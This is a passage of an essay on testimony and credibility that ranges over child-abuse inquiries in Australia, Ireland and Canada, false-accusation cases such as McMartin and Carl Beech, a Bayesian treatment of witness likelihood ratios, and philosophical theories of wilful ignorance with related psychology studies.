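In 1971 and 1972 Denis Ryan, a detective in Mildura, Victoria, collected statements from people who said the local monsignor, John Day, had abused them as children. Ryan's superiors took him off the case and ordered him to another post. He resigned, and Day was never prosecuted.

Other Australians pressed for action for years afterwards. The Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse's *Final Report* (2017) acknowledges repeated calls on governments before 2012, and its *Interim Report* (2014) describes earlier inquiries as limited in scope. The federal government ordered a national inquiry after what the South China Morning Post called a decade of pressure.

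The royal commission, which ran from 2013 to 2017, held 57 public hearings and 8,013 private sessions, according to its announcement *Final Report released*. In a private session, a survivor talked to one or two commissioners without taking an oath or facing cross-examination. VINE's *Recommendations from Australian Royal Commission into Child Sexual Abuse* (2018) reports that 58 per cent of survivors described abuse in religious institutions and 32 per cent in government ones. People chose whether to come forward, so these figures may not represent institutional abuse as a whole.

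Survivors in the private sessions had taken 23.9 years on average to tell anyone, and men took about five years longer than women. The average leaves out survivors who never told anyone, so it is probably too low. But many of the survivors were children when hardly anyone discussed such abuse, and children today may speak sooner.

By the time a survivor spoke, the abuser might be dead and the legal deadline for suing might have passed. Lawyers could also ask why she had waited, implying that she had made up the abuse. Long delays are common among people who report abuse, as the commission's figure shows, but a late accusation can still be false. Memory can go wrong over decades, and some day-care cases showed that even prompt accusations can be false.

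### What stopped the complaints

A boy in an Irish industrial school who reported a Brother for abuse risked a beating. The commission found that managers did not listen to such boys or believe them, and at worst treated them as corrupted and punished them severely. Former residents of Letterfrack, a remote school in Galway, had kept quiet out of shame and fear that they would be punished or that nobody would believe them. Children who expect not to be believed may never complain, so the number of rejected complaints understates the damage.

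It was usually a child's word against a priest's or a Brother's. Credibility excess matters here because the more a hearer trusts the accused, the more evidence the child needs. The Christian Brothers promised one family, whom the Ryan Report calls the Murphys, that they would investigate a complaint properly. The family trusted them, but the Brothers did not investigate, withheld information, and supported the abuser.

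Accused institutions also tended to hold the evidence. Some of the best proof against the Christian Brothers came from their own files in Rome. In Ireland, the first chair of the commission, Mary Laffoy, resigned in 2003, complaining of obstruction by the Department of Education, which held most of the records. In Canada, former pupils of St Anne's school at Fort Albany, Ontario, were claiming compensation from the government, which had police files on abuse there but did not disclose them until a judge ordered it to in 2014.

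Confidentiality could protect survivors or isolate them. An Irish law set up a compensation board in 2002, and claimants who accepted payment gave up the right to sue. The law also made it an offence to publish details of a claim that might identify the people or the institution involved. A survivor might well want her name kept private, but the ban made it hard for her to find out who else had accused the same man.

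In Canada, claimants described their abuse to adjudicators under a promise of confidentiality. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honoring the Truth* argued that nobody should destroy those records without consulting the claimants. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the records should be destroyed after fifteen years unless the claimant asked to preserve them. The ruling respects each claimant's choice, but it may leave an archival silence, where a group's own words are missing from the surviving records.

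Some children could not describe their abuse in words that adults understood. Young children seldom had words for sexual abuse, and deaf and disabled children often could not make staff understand them. At the school in Amos, Quebec, John Kistabish learned French, which his parents did not speak, and lost his Algonquin. The school had taken away the language he needed to tell them about the abuse there, and when he tried, "it didn't work".

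The adults had words for the abuse, but these obscured the harm to the child. One file on a Brother at the Salthill school in Galway mentions "a grave indiscretion with one of the boys". Such language treated the abuse as a failing in the man's religious life rather than an injury to the boy. Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice covers part of this, though the men who wrote such files had an obvious reason to prefer vague terms.

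### How survivors got a hearing

In 1987 Nora Bernard, who had attended the Shubenacadie residential school, began interviewing other former pupils in her kitchen in Truro, Nova Scotia. In 1990 Phil Fontaine, a Manitoba chief, spoke publicly about his own abuse. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada reports that more than 8,500 survivors had sued by October 2001, and estimates that there were over 18,000 lawsuits by 2005. When many people who have never met describe the same man or the same dormitory, their accounts are harder to dismiss as mistakes or lies than a single person's accusation.

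Judges would award money for assaults but not for the loss of a language or a culture. In 2004 Ontario's appeal court allowed former pupils of one school to sue as a group, and within months the federal government agreed to negotiate. The settlement, which the courts approved in 2007, paid every former pupil $10,000 for the first year at a school and $3,000 for each further year. Nobody had to prove an assault to get this money, so the settlement treated attendance itself as an injury. People who had suffered physical or sexual abuse could claim more. But the government was facing 18,000 lawsuits, which gave it a financial reason to settle, whatever it thought of the people suing.

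The settlement also paid for a truth commission. The commission had conducted 6,750 interviews by the time it published its summary report in June 2015, according to CRIN's *Forced schooling of aboriginal children was ‘cultural genocide,’ truth commission finds* (2015). It could not compel anyone to produce documents, and in 2013 it needed a court ruling to make the government search the national archives for them.

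Journalists did more in Ireland. In 1999 the state broadcaster showed *States of Fear*, a documentary series by Mary Raftery in which survivors described the industrial schools. The prime minister, Bertie Ahern, apologised in May, while the series was running, and the government promised a commission. Unlike Canada's, it could demand files and question the congregations. It also considered whether publicity, lobby groups or the prospect of compensation had contaminated the testimony.

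The apology did not settle who would pay. The Oireachtas' *Ryan Report on the Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse* (2009) records a debate in which a member of parliament complained that a minister had made a secret deal with the congregations on his last day in office. It capped their contribution at about 100 million Irish pounds and left taxpayers to pay the rest, however much that was.

### Ignorance or concealment

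The congregations told the Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse (the Ryan commission) that people at the time did not understand sexual abuse or know that abusers reoffend. The commission did not accept this. Sexual abuse of children was already a crime, and the files showed that superiors knew the same men were abusing again. Superiors generally reported lay staff to the police but dealt with members of their own congregations internally, often by moving them to another school. They would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently if they had not known that the abuse was a crime.

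Disbelief cannot explain every case either. A junior Brother at the Tralee school reported a colleague's sexual misconduct to successive superiors. Three of them failed to deal with it, and the colleague stayed on the staff for twenty years. The Canadian commission found that Indian Affairs had covered up abuse and interfered with police investigations, according to APTN National News.

Some people failed children without organising a cover-up. Bill Kenneally, a basketball coach in Waterford, admitted to senior Irish police in 1987 that he had abused boys. They did not charge him, and he did not go to prison until 2016. An inquiry reported on the case in June 2026. According to The Irish Times' *State blindness to abuse outlined by Bill Kenneally report* (2026), he had received "favourable treatment". The Irish Times' *No finding of cover-up, conspiracy or collusion in Kenneally report* (2026)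 reports that the prime minister told parliament the inquiry had found a "gross dereliction of duty" but no cover-up. The police apparently did not think the abuse Kenneally had admitted was serious enough to act on.

Members of the public knew less, but they did know something. Local people worked in the Irish schools, and witnesses thought many of them realised that the children had a hard life. Readers of the *Ottawa Citizen* had seen Bryce's figures. The Tyee (2025), a Canadian news site, argues that, whatever the outcome of the separate dispute over unmarked graves, the commission's history shows that officials repeatedly ignored the effects of bad conditions.

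Sexual abuse was therefore not a moral blind spot for the people who concealed it. Taking Indigenous children from their families is a better candidate for one. Many supporters of the policy sincerely thought they were helping the children, and they could hold that view without hiding anything. When Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised in 2008, he said that the policy was wrong and had rested on an assumption that Indigenous cultures were inferior. Former pupils had spent two decades explaining what it had done to them, which gives the fourth step some support, although the parents had objected from the start.

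In both countries, survivors were heard too late for their testimony to close the schools. The last Canadian residential schools shut in the late 1990s, before the settlement. Ireland began dismantling its industrial schools after an official report in 1970, almost thirty years before Ahern's apology.

### Irish claims in 2025 and 2026

Louise O'Keeffe was eight when Leo Hickey, the principal of her state-funded school in County Cork, abused her in 1973. Two years earlier, a parent had complained about him to the priest in charge. Hickey was later charged with 387 counts involving 21 girls and pleaded guilty to 21 sample counts. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland had failed to protect her.

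Ireland then offered payments to others abused at school, but only if they could show that someone had complained about the same abuser before. That condition excluded people whose abuser had frightened every earlier victim into silence. In 2019 a retired judge found that the condition did not follow from the European ruling. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach promises engagement with victims of abuse in Co Cork school* (2026) reports that nineteen women were planning to sue the state for not paying them redress.

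A new Commission of Investigation is examining day and boarding schools. In October 2026 it opened a survey for survivors and witnesses of sexual abuse between 1927 and 2013, according to The Irish World's *Historical Child Sexual Abuse in Irish Schools Survey Opens for Survivors* (2026). The government has estimated there could be more than 40,000 survivors. Earlier Irish inquiries let people speak to a confidential committee, but the *Scoping Report* (2024) explains that such a committee could not make findings or name abusers. The new survey requires survivors to give their name, contact details and school, according to The Irish Times' *Hundreds who survived sex abuse in Irish schools invited to share experiences* (2026). That will help investigators connect complaints about the same man, but it may put off people who have never told anyone.

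## From the 1990s: false testimony, and how much weight a witness deserves

Police, publishers and juries have also made the opposite mistake of believing false stories. Some did so partly because they knew how often others had dismissed real victims.

### The day-care cases

In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, accused a teacher at the McMartin preschool of molesting her son. Investigators questioned other pupils in highly suggestive ways, and some of the children described satanic rituals in underground tunnels. Prosecutors charged members of the McMartin family, who ran the school, with hundreds of acts of abuse. The trials were the longest and most expensive in American history up to then, but they produced no convictions, and prosecutors dropped the last charges in 1990. In New Jersey, Kelly Michaels spent five years in prison for supposedly abusing children at the Wee Care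 nursery before an appeal court reversed her conviction.

Psychologists later tested interview techniques from the McMartin transcripts on preschool children who had met a visitor to their classroom (Garven, Wood and colleagues, *More than suggestion*, 1998). The rate of false accusations against the visitor was 58 per cent among 36 children interviewed with these techniques, and 17 per cent among 30 who were asked only suggestive questions. In a follow-up with 120 children aged five to seven, *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims* (2000), rewarding children for their answers raised the rate from 12 to 35 per cent. Accusing a visitor of misbehaving in class is much less serious than accusing a teacher of sexual abuse, which could not be tested ethically.

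*Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) analysed 54 interviews and found suggestive techniques much more common in those two cases than in the files of a child protection service. But children can pick up false details without anyone pressing them. Preschoolers' memories can change after they overhear adults or talk to other children, and the effect can last up to a year, according to the review *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*. A small child may also lose track of where she heard something, or tell an adult what she imagines the adult wants to hear, as *The effects of stereotypes and suggestions on preschoolers reports* explains. Experiments support this last claim for young children under pressure, whereas Leopold's commissioners had made it about Congolese witnesses as a race.

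Interviewers can avoid much of this by asking open questions and letting the child supply the content. They can still be warm. *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* reports that more children disclose abuse when interviewers follow a revised protocol that adds rapport and emotional support.

*Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Sullivan and Neal, 2026) examines all 339 such cases in an American register of exonerations. Case summaries mentioned suggestive questioning in 43 per cent of the convictions from 1981 to 1990 and in 11 per cent of those from 2011 to 2020. The share of cases involving claims of satanic abuse or similar hysteria fell from a third to none. The more recent errors are harder to spot, because the cases look much like true ones. In nearly half of all the exonerated cases,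 the child had waited at least a week before telling anyone, and children who really were abused often wait too.

Courts overturn some convictions because of official misconduct or bad lawyers, so the register cannot show how many of these people were innocent. A false accusation can also hide a real crime. Bernard Baran, a childcare worker charged in 1984, was exonerated after evidence of coercive questioning came out. But one of the children had gonorrhoea of the throat, so somebody else had probably abused that child.

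### Binjamin Wilkomirski

In 1995 a Swiss musician calling himself Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a memoir of surviving Nazi concentration camps as a small Jewish child from Latvia. It won prizes in several countries, and critics compared it with Primo Levi's work. The author was really Bruno Grosjean, who came from Biel, was not Jewish, and had seen the camps only as a tourist. His literary agency hired the historian Stefan Maechler to investigate, and Maechler concluded in *The Wilkomirski Affair* that the memoir was invented. A DNA test confirmed the author's identity in 2002.

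Peeters (2018) recounts that the Swiss journalist Hanno Helbling wrote to warn the publisher before the book came out. His letter pointed out inconsistencies and gave the author's name as Bruno Dössekker, with the surname of the author's adoptive parents. According to Maliszewski's *A Holocaust Fantasy*, production stopped while the agent and publisher looked into the inconsistencies. They then accepted Wilkomirski's explanation that Swiss officials had given him another boy's identity and still refused to admit it. On that theory, any document that contradicted him was part of the cover-up and could be dismissed. Patients diagnosed as feeble-minded had faced the reverse problem, since anything they said could be used against them.

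Maliszewski thinks that reverence for the subject led many reviewers to keep their doubts to themselves. He also thinks that Wilkomirski had mostly deceived himself. Swissinfo's *Zurich withdraws literary award* reports that Wilkomirski said he had recovered his memories after therapy. If he believed them, his tears at public readings were sincere, but they were not evidence that he had been in a camp. A woman called Laura Grabowski, whom he claimed to have known in a camp, supported his story. She was also a fraud, and had written a discredited account of satanic abuse under another name.

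### Carl Beech and the policy of belief

In 2012 a television documentary broadcast allegations of sexual offences by Jimmy Savile, a British presenter who had died the year before. HMICFRS (2020), the police inspectorate, notes that many more people then reported abuse from long ago. One of them was Carl Beech, a trained nurse, who said that his dead stepfather had introduced him to a group of abusers. Wiltshire Police found nothing to support his story and closed the case in 2013. The following year he gave the Metropolitan Police a list of politicians, army commanders and intelligence chiefs, and said he had seen three children murdered.

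Carl Beech had made all of it up. The judge's sentencing remarks, Judiciary of England and Wales' *Regina -v- Carl Beech* (2019), describe how he found most of his names and places on the internet and wept in police interviews. He also invented a childhood friend and wrote to people involved in the investigation as that friend. Police searched the homes of people he had accused, and some of the accused and their relatives died before the investigation ended. Beech collected £22,000 in compensation and spent part of it on the deposit for a Ford Mustang. He received 18 years in prison, including sentences for voyeurism and indecent images of children. The judge said Beech's lies would deter real victims from coming forward, because they might now expect people to doubt them.

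BBC News' *Carl Beech* acknowledges that the BBC itself, a national newspaper and the website Exaro gave Beech's story prominence. A senior police officer had publicly called the allegations "credible and true".

The Metropolitan Police asked a retired judge, Henriques, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Independent Review of the Metropolitan Police Service's handling* (2019), he blamed a policy of believing anyone who reported a sexual offence. The policy dated from a 2002 notice that told officers to accept such allegations as truthful at first. Henriques argued that an officer who has to believe the accuser cannot test the account, and in effect has to disbelieve the suspect. He cited David Bryant, whom a jury in another force's area had convicted of a sexual assault alleged to date from the 1970s. The accuser claimed that he had lost a boxing career because of the assault. The police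 did not check this claim, which was untrue. Bryant's wife hired a private investigator, and Bryant won his appeal in 2016.

Simon Bailey, the chief constable who led national policy on child abuse, defended the practice of starting by believing the complainant. He said that police cynicism had kept victims from reporting for years, that starting from doubt would do so again, and that officers should still change their minds if credible evidence pointed the other way. Henriques replied that in many old cases there is no such evidence, only one person's word against another's. The complainants he interviewed wanted a thorough investigation and had not expected instant belief. But they had all come forward, so they could not tell him how many others a less welcoming policy would deter. He recommended that officers keep an open mind from the start while showing no disbelief.

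The policy was only one cause of the failings. The Justice Gap's *Met forced to revisit policy of automatically believing victims* reports that the inspectorate called them "partly attributable" to officers' belief in Beech. The Justice Gap also reports that Henriques had counted 43 failings in that investigation.

### How many accusations are false

Bailey told Henriques, off the cuff, that 0.1 per cent of complaints were false. Elish Angiolini's review of rape investigations in London had cited an analysis of 299 cases, which found 36 false complaints (12 per cent) on a broad definition and nine (3 per cent) on a narrow one. Denne and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 7,672 child maltreatment investigations, in which investigators suspected a false report in 12 per cent of cases involving a custody dispute and in a smaller share of cases overall.

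These figures measure different things. Counting only proven lies misses those never exposed, while counting suspected lies includes true reports that investigators wrongly doubted, perhaps out of prejudice. Many cases end without anyone establishing what happened, so a researcher has to leave them out or guess. Henriques concluded that nobody can ever know the true rate.

Even an exact rate of false complaints would be little help in judging a single one. If 5 per cent were false, an officer who believed every complaint would usually be right, but a story about generals and spy chiefs murdering children is not an average complaint. Authorities also make the opposite error and drop true complaints. Denne and colleagues cite a study of 500 reports of child sexual abuse in one American state, in which prosecutors pursued fewer than a fifth, and some of the rest were presumably true.

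### Rigoberta Menchú

Rigoberta Menchú, a Mayan activist from Guatemala, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1992. Her autobiography, which Elisabeth Burgos-Debray edited from testimony Menchú gave in 1982, made the army's violence known abroad. The New York Review of Books' *Rigoberta Menchu* retells the book's most famous scene, in which soldiers torture her 16-year-old brother Petrocinio and burn him alive in front of a crowd. The anthropologist David Stoll began to doubt this account in 1989 while interviewing villagers nearby, according to Stanford Magazine's *truth and consequences*.

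According to Marxists Internet Archive's *Rigoberta Menchú*, Stoll found that soldiers had executed Petrocinio and possibly burned his body afterwards. Salon (1999) reports a second charge, that a brother Menchú said she watched starve to death had died before she was born. Stoll also found that her father's great land dispute was with his own Mayan in-laws, not with wealthy landowners of Spanish descent. The Christian Century regrets that Stoll left almost all his informants unnamed, which makes his witnesses hard to check too.

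Menchú said that her testimony combined several people's stories. The Nation's *Bitter Fruit for Rigoberta* argued that such distortions were probably necessary to get past the media's indifference. That defence is risky because readers had taken the book for an eyewitness account, and when details proved inaccurate, some commentators called her a fraud, as scholars had called James Williams. But the claim that the army was massacring Mayan civilians never depended on her word alone. Guatemala's truth commission confirmed it with testimony from thousands of other people in February 1999, a few months after Stoll's charges became news.

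The land dispute matters more than how Petrocinio died, because it affects what readers conclude about the causes of the war. Stoll thought that guerrillas often provoked army atrocities to win support, and that villagers who backed neither side suffered most. Counting the army's victims cannot show whether he was right.

### Kamloops

In May 2021 the Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced that ground-penetrating radar had found the remains of 215 children at the former Kamloops residential school in British Columbia. Radar detects disturbed soil, which may indicate a grave, tree roots or an old trench, and only excavation could show how many of the finds are graves. *Unearthing the truth about residential schools* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) still described them as 215 anomalies and "potential unmarked graves". Scott Hamilton, an archaeologist who works for a survivor-led organisation, complained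 in the same article that almost every other search team had expected "gee-whiz science" to solve the problem.

The evidence that children died at residential schools is separate and much stronger. Peter Bryce got his figures in 1907 from the schools' own principals, and Canada's truth commission later counted more than 3,000 deaths in school and government records. Hobson (2026) reports in *Kinew sits with First Nations leaders to honour children* that Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, visited the site of the Brandon school in September 2026 and spoke of pupils whose deaths appear in church records and newspapers.

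*Who's Behind the Residential School Denialism Movement?* (Enns, 2026) describes a network of retired academics and think tanks that disputes established findings about the schools. British Columbia's chiefs condemned such denial in UBCIC's *Fifth Anniversary of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc Announcement* (2026). A critic can fairly say that nobody has confirmed 215 graves. But to conclude from this that the recorded deaths did not happen, or that survivors lied about abuse, is to repeat the mistake that critics of the 1915 report on Belgium made.

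### The likelihood ratio

A hearer can use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how far a report should change her mind. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that the witness would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that the witness would make it if it were false. If those probabilities are 50% and 5%, the ratio is 10. The hearer takes the odds she would have given before hearing anyone and multiplies them by the ratio.

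Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain man at an orphanage is abusing children. Three former residents who have never met then accuse him, and each report is 10 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds become 1 × 10 × 10 × 10 to 99, or 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent. A prejudiced hearer who treats each report as only twice as likely if he is guilty gets odds of 8 to 99, or about 7 per cent.

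| | After one witness | After three independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fair hearer (ratio 10) | 9% | 91% |
| Prejudiced hearer (ratio 2) | 2% | 7% |

The credibility deficit is only about 7 points after one witness, which might be mistaken for caution, but it grows to about 84 points after three. The prejudiced hearer would need ten independent witnesses to become as confident as the fair hearer is after three.

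The multiplication is valid only if the witnesses are independent. If all three are repeating one person's story, the second and third add nothing. The fair answer is then about 9 per cent, and anyone who multiplied anyway would believe the accusation far too strongly. Beech invented a friend to get his own story counted twice. The McMartin children were real people, but many of their accusations came out of the same kind of interview. Most groups of witnesses are partly independent, since people who have heard the same rumour may also have memories of their own.

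Bad questioning lowers the ratio too. Suppose a child who had seen a visitor misbehave would say so 90 per cent of the time. If Garven and colleagues' rates are the chance of a false accusation, the child's accusation has a ratio of about 5 after suggestive questions (90 divided by 17) but only about 1.6 after the McMartin techniques (90 divided by 58). A guilty man would benefit, because the children's accusations would then be only weak evidence against him.

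The calculation also helps separate prejudice from honest disbelief. Prejudice against a witness lowers the ratio, while an event far outside the hearer's experience lowers the starting odds. If those odds are one in a million, three independent reports, each with a ratio of 10, raise the probability to only 0.1 per cent. Felix Frankfurter may have been in a similar position when he heard Jan Karski in 1943, though by then he had plenty of other evidence. Prejudice can also affect the starting odds. Someone who assumes that priests never abuse children will start too low, and may honestly think he is being careful.

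Nobody can measure a real witness's ratio exactly, but a hearer can ask whether a liar or a mistaken person could have said the same thing. Beech's correct names and places were weak evidence because anyone could have looked them up. The aim is to be well calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the stories a hearer thinks 90 per cent likely are true. Calibration is hard to check because the truth about many accusations never comes out.

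Anyone who takes literally an instruction to believe every complainant must set the probability that a complaint is true at 100 per cent before investigating, and no later evidence can lower it. A hearer who distrusts everyone in a group gives each member's testimony a likelihood ratio of 1, and will be no more convinced after a hundred such witnesses than before the first. The old competency rules forced American juries to treat Black witnesses this way.

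"Believe victims" works better as a rule about what to do. A 9 per cent chance that a man is abusing children is far too low to convict him or name him in public, but it is more than enough reason to record the complaint, question him and look for other witnesses. The police who dropped the Mount Cashel case in 1975 had evidence that made abuse far more likely than that.

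## From 1997: theories of ignorance that is actively kept up

The likelihood-ratio calculation assumes a hearer who wants to know the truth. Some philosophers think that people who benefit from an injustice often don't want to know, and stay ignorant of things they could easily find out. These critics found Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice too passive. She had compared gaps in shared concepts to holes in the ozone layer, where the people living under them get burned.

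Medina objects that this comparison can make a gap look like bad luck, although people's behaviour also caused the holes in the ozone layer. He thinks a gap lasts because people who try to describe an experience are ignored or have their words twisted. For example, a woman who complains of harassment may be told that it was harmless flirting. People find her harder to believe because her experience has no accepted term, and because they doubt her, they also dismiss any new term she proposes.

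According to Beverley's *Speak No Evil*, part of the dispute was verbal. Fricker had written about a society's "collective" concepts, and some readers took her to mean every concept that anyone in the society had. On that reading, victims could not have had their own concepts. In 2016 she explained that she meant the concepts almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. That definition allows a group to have its own concepts, but it doesn't explain why outsiders fail to learn them.

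### White ignorance

The Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had become unable to understand the world they had made. He developed the idea in a 2007 essay, "White Ignorance". The term means false belief or missing knowledge about race that racial domination produces and maintains.

Mills describes several causes of this ignorance that reinforce each other. People tend to notice what their concepts prepare them to notice. Schoolbooks and monuments influence which parts of the past people remember, and people discount the testimony of anyone who remembers it differently. They also have an interest in not checking whether their beliefs are true.

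One of his examples is Herman Melville's story *Benito Cereno*. An American captain, Amasa Delano, boards a Spanish slave ship where the Africans have seized control and are forcing the surviving crew to pretend that nothing has happened. Delano sees that the Spanish captain is terrified and that some of the Africans are handling hatchets. Despite all this evidence, he finds an innocent explanation for everything, however far-fetched, because his beliefs about race keep him from imagining that Black people could organise a revolt.

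Mills's concept of white ignorance includes mistakes about right and wrong as well as about facts, so it can be a moral blind spot, and it does not require ill will. A child who learns from a textbook that colonial rule was kind may honestly believe it for life, and Black people can absorb the same beliefs. Medina cites Mills for the point that enslaved people found many ways to speak out against slavery, and calls it a dangerous fiction that there was ever a time when nobody saw that slavery was wrong.

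White ignorance also differs from Fricker's main cases in who gets hurt. Carmita Wood suffered because a concept was missing. In white ignorance, white people lack the concepts and other people suffer as a result. White people may gain from not understanding, because understanding could embarrass them and weaken their authority. The philosopher Robert Bernasconi has written of a need not to know.

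### Testimony cut short and concepts refused

In 2011 the American philosopher Kristie Dotson described what she calls testimonial smothering, in which a speaker leaves out whatever she expects her audience not to take in. In her account, this happens when the subject is risky for the speaker and the audience has shown that it can't understand the subject, apparently because of a predictable and harmful ignorance.

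Dotson takes an example from the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black woman who was working in a library when a white woman asked what she was researching. Harvin said it was raising Black sons in this society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons. Harvin pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation, so the woman probably never learned that there was an answer.

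Armenians in Turkey face a harsher version, according to Altanian and El Kassar in *Epistemic Injustice and Collective Wrongdoing*. The state and its schools teach a history that denies the genocide of 1915–16, and Armenians who mention it meet so much resistance that some stop speaking about it. Others may then take their silence to mean they have no complaint, as visitors to plantations did when enslaved people praised their masters. Fricker's own theory seems to leave out such cases. On Beverley's reading, she thinks a hermeneutical injustice happens only when somebody tries to make an experience understood, so a person who has given up trying does not suffer one at that moment.

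Gaile Pohlhaus, another American philosopher, argued in 2012 that victims often have the concepts they need and that more powerful people refuse to learn them. She calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. This ignorance is easy to keep up because people usually have to use a concept for a while before they can see what it describes. Someone who dismisses a concept at the start never gets that far, and goes on thinking that it describes nothing.

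Pohlhaus applies this to the trial of Tom Robinson. Black people in the town could make sense of his story, but the white jurors would not use what their Black neighbours knew. Altanian and El Kassar report Seunghyun Song's argument about a real case, the Japanese army's abuse of women in its military brothels during the Second World War. Song argues that the survivors suffer a hermeneutical injustice because Japan rejects the term "sexual slavery". But Japanese officials presumably understand the term, and they may reject it because accepting it would make it harder to refuse compensation. Self-interest could therefore explain this case without any ignorance.

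Courts can also impose their own concepts on people. Altanian and El Kassar describe a case in the Inter-American human rights system about oil extraction on the land of the Sarayaku, an Indigenous people in Ecuador. The Sarayaku had to describe their relation to the land as "property", a term that did not fit. The court treated environmental scientists' statements about what drilling would do as claims about the environment, but it treated the Sarayaku's statements as expressions of a worldview, so it had no need to ask whether the Sarayaku's were true.

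### Excess credibility and imposed silence

Medina disagrees with Fricker's view that credibility excess seldom counts as testimonial injustice. He argues that people judge credibility by comparison, so a jury that trusts one witness too much will often trust the opposing witness too little. In his reading of the Robinson trial, the jurors' readiness to believe a white accuser was part of the same injustice as their refusal to believe Robinson.

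Altanian and El Kassar summarise his later work on American jails, which builds on Jennifer Lackey's study of false confessions. Interrogators coerce or manipulate some suspects into confessing to things they didn't do. The authorities then give those confessions too much weight, even though this is when suspects have the least control over what they say. But when the same people call for medical help, guards may take it as an attempt to get special treatment or distract staff.

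Medina also thinks people can suffer an injustice when they keep quiet by choice. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins studied why Black American women said so little in public about rape and incest in their own communities. They had the words to describe it and talked about sexuality among themselves. But they feared that outsiders would use what they said to stigmatise Black men, and a long-standing stereotype already portrayed Black women as promiscuous. Medina counts their silence as an injustice because speaking would have exposed them to harms that other women did not face.

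### Three objections

The term "white ignorance" may cover too much. Mills applied it to both deliberate racists and children with bad textbooks, who might need different remedies, such as punishment or a better book. In 2021 the philosopher Annette Martín pointed out that some writers treat white ignorance as wilful avoidance and others as faulty thinking. She defines it by the social processes that produce it. The reasoning can also become circular if a critic takes someone's denial of ignorance as more proof of it, as a doctor could with a patient who denied being feeble-minded. Mills limited the term to ignorance that race helps to cause, but it is often hard to find out what caused a particular person's false belief.

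A more damaging objection is that the people responsible were indifferent rather than ignorant. The philosopher Kate Manne has argued that people who treat others brutally often recognise them as fully human, and punish them as rivals or for getting above their station. Many of the officials in the cases from Virginia, Japan and Ireland also knew what they were doing. The idea of a need not to know partly answers this objection, because anyone who takes trouble to avoid a fact must suspect roughly what it is, and so is partly informed. But someone like that is not much like the sincere and reflective person of the original claim, who would have changed his mind if told.

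Victims can be mistaken too, as the Black South Africans who approved of apartheid's ideas in Gibson's survey may have been. A new concept can also be a bad one. In the 1980s, campaigners accused sceptics of refusing to listen to children about satanic ritual abuse, and people who learned to use the concept began to see signs of such abuse everywhere. Pohlhaus is right that people have to try out a concept to understand it, but they also need a way to check whether what it describes exists.

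### Knowing history and seeing racism

The psychologists Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter tested a small part of Mills's theory in *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013). They asked whether white Americans see less racism today partly because they know less about past racism. The name comes from a Bob Marley song about knowing your history.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance* describes a history test given to 199 white and 74 Black students. Some of the statements were about well-documented racist incidents, and others were about plausible ones that the researchers had made up. The researchers measured how well students told the two kinds apart, so a student who called every statement true would have scored poorly. Black students recognised more of the real incidents and did not accept more of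 the false ones, so they weren't simply readier to believe any claim of racism. They also perceived more racism in the present, and the difference in historical knowledge accounted for part of that gap.

This fits the first of the four steps, but it doesn't show that ignorance of history caused white students to see less racism. Students who already notice racism may read more about its past. The study also could not show which group judged the present more accurately, because the questions about the present, unlike the history test, had no right answers.

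*Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern among Black and white students at a single, racially diverse university. It then reports an experiment in which people who learned how American housing policy had discriminated against Black people acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. The experiment is better evidence for the third step, because it suggests that missing knowledge had kept some people from seeing a present wrong. But it was brief, and its participants learned from a history lesson rather than from people who had lost their homes.

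Jason Strickhouser, Ethan Zell and Kara Harris got a different result in two replications with 420 students in another part of the country, reported in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (2018). Black and white students did not differ significantly in their knowledge of past racism, so that knowledge could not explain why they perceived present-day racism differently.

Zell later suggested that politics might account for the conflicting results, since conservative white people may know less about past racism than liberal ones. He and his colleagues surveyed 463 white adults for *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). According to PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*, participants judged whether 16 statements about Black history were true. White Republicans knew less than white Democrats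 and perceived less racism, and the difference in knowledge statistically explained part of the gap in how they judged individual cases. Like the 2013 study, this supports a link between knowledge and perception but does not show whether one causes the other.

*Perceptions of racism in voter suppression* (Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam, 2025) reports the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to cure ignorance with information. Some of the study's 243 Black and white American participants received a lesson on the history of racism in voting rules. The lesson worked best on people who placed little importance on their racial identity. Among white participants who placed great importance on theirs, those who received the lesson perceived less racism than those who did not. This is what one would expect if some people have a need to stay ignorant. It also means that some errors persist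 because people reject what they hear. For them the third step fails, and more testimony from victims might even make them more certain.

Experiments on colonial history have had mixed results too. In *From Portuguese Colonial Representations to Racist Endorsement*, Meuer, Guerra and colleagues (2026) gave 220 people a positive textbook account of Portugal's empire, a negative account, or neutral material. Those who read the negative account agreed less with the idea that some races are naturally less intelligent or hard-working than others, but they were no less likely to call some cultures superior. The researchers compared them with the other two groups combined, so part of the difference may be because the textbook account made people more racist.

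Meuer and colleagues also describe an experiment that Lastrego and colleagues ran in Belgium, more than a century after African witnesses testified about the rubber trade. Belgians who read that their country had developed its colonies had more negative attitudes towards Congolese people and were less willing to compensate for past wrongs. Reading an account of exploitation had the opposite effect.

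### Stories on the doorstep

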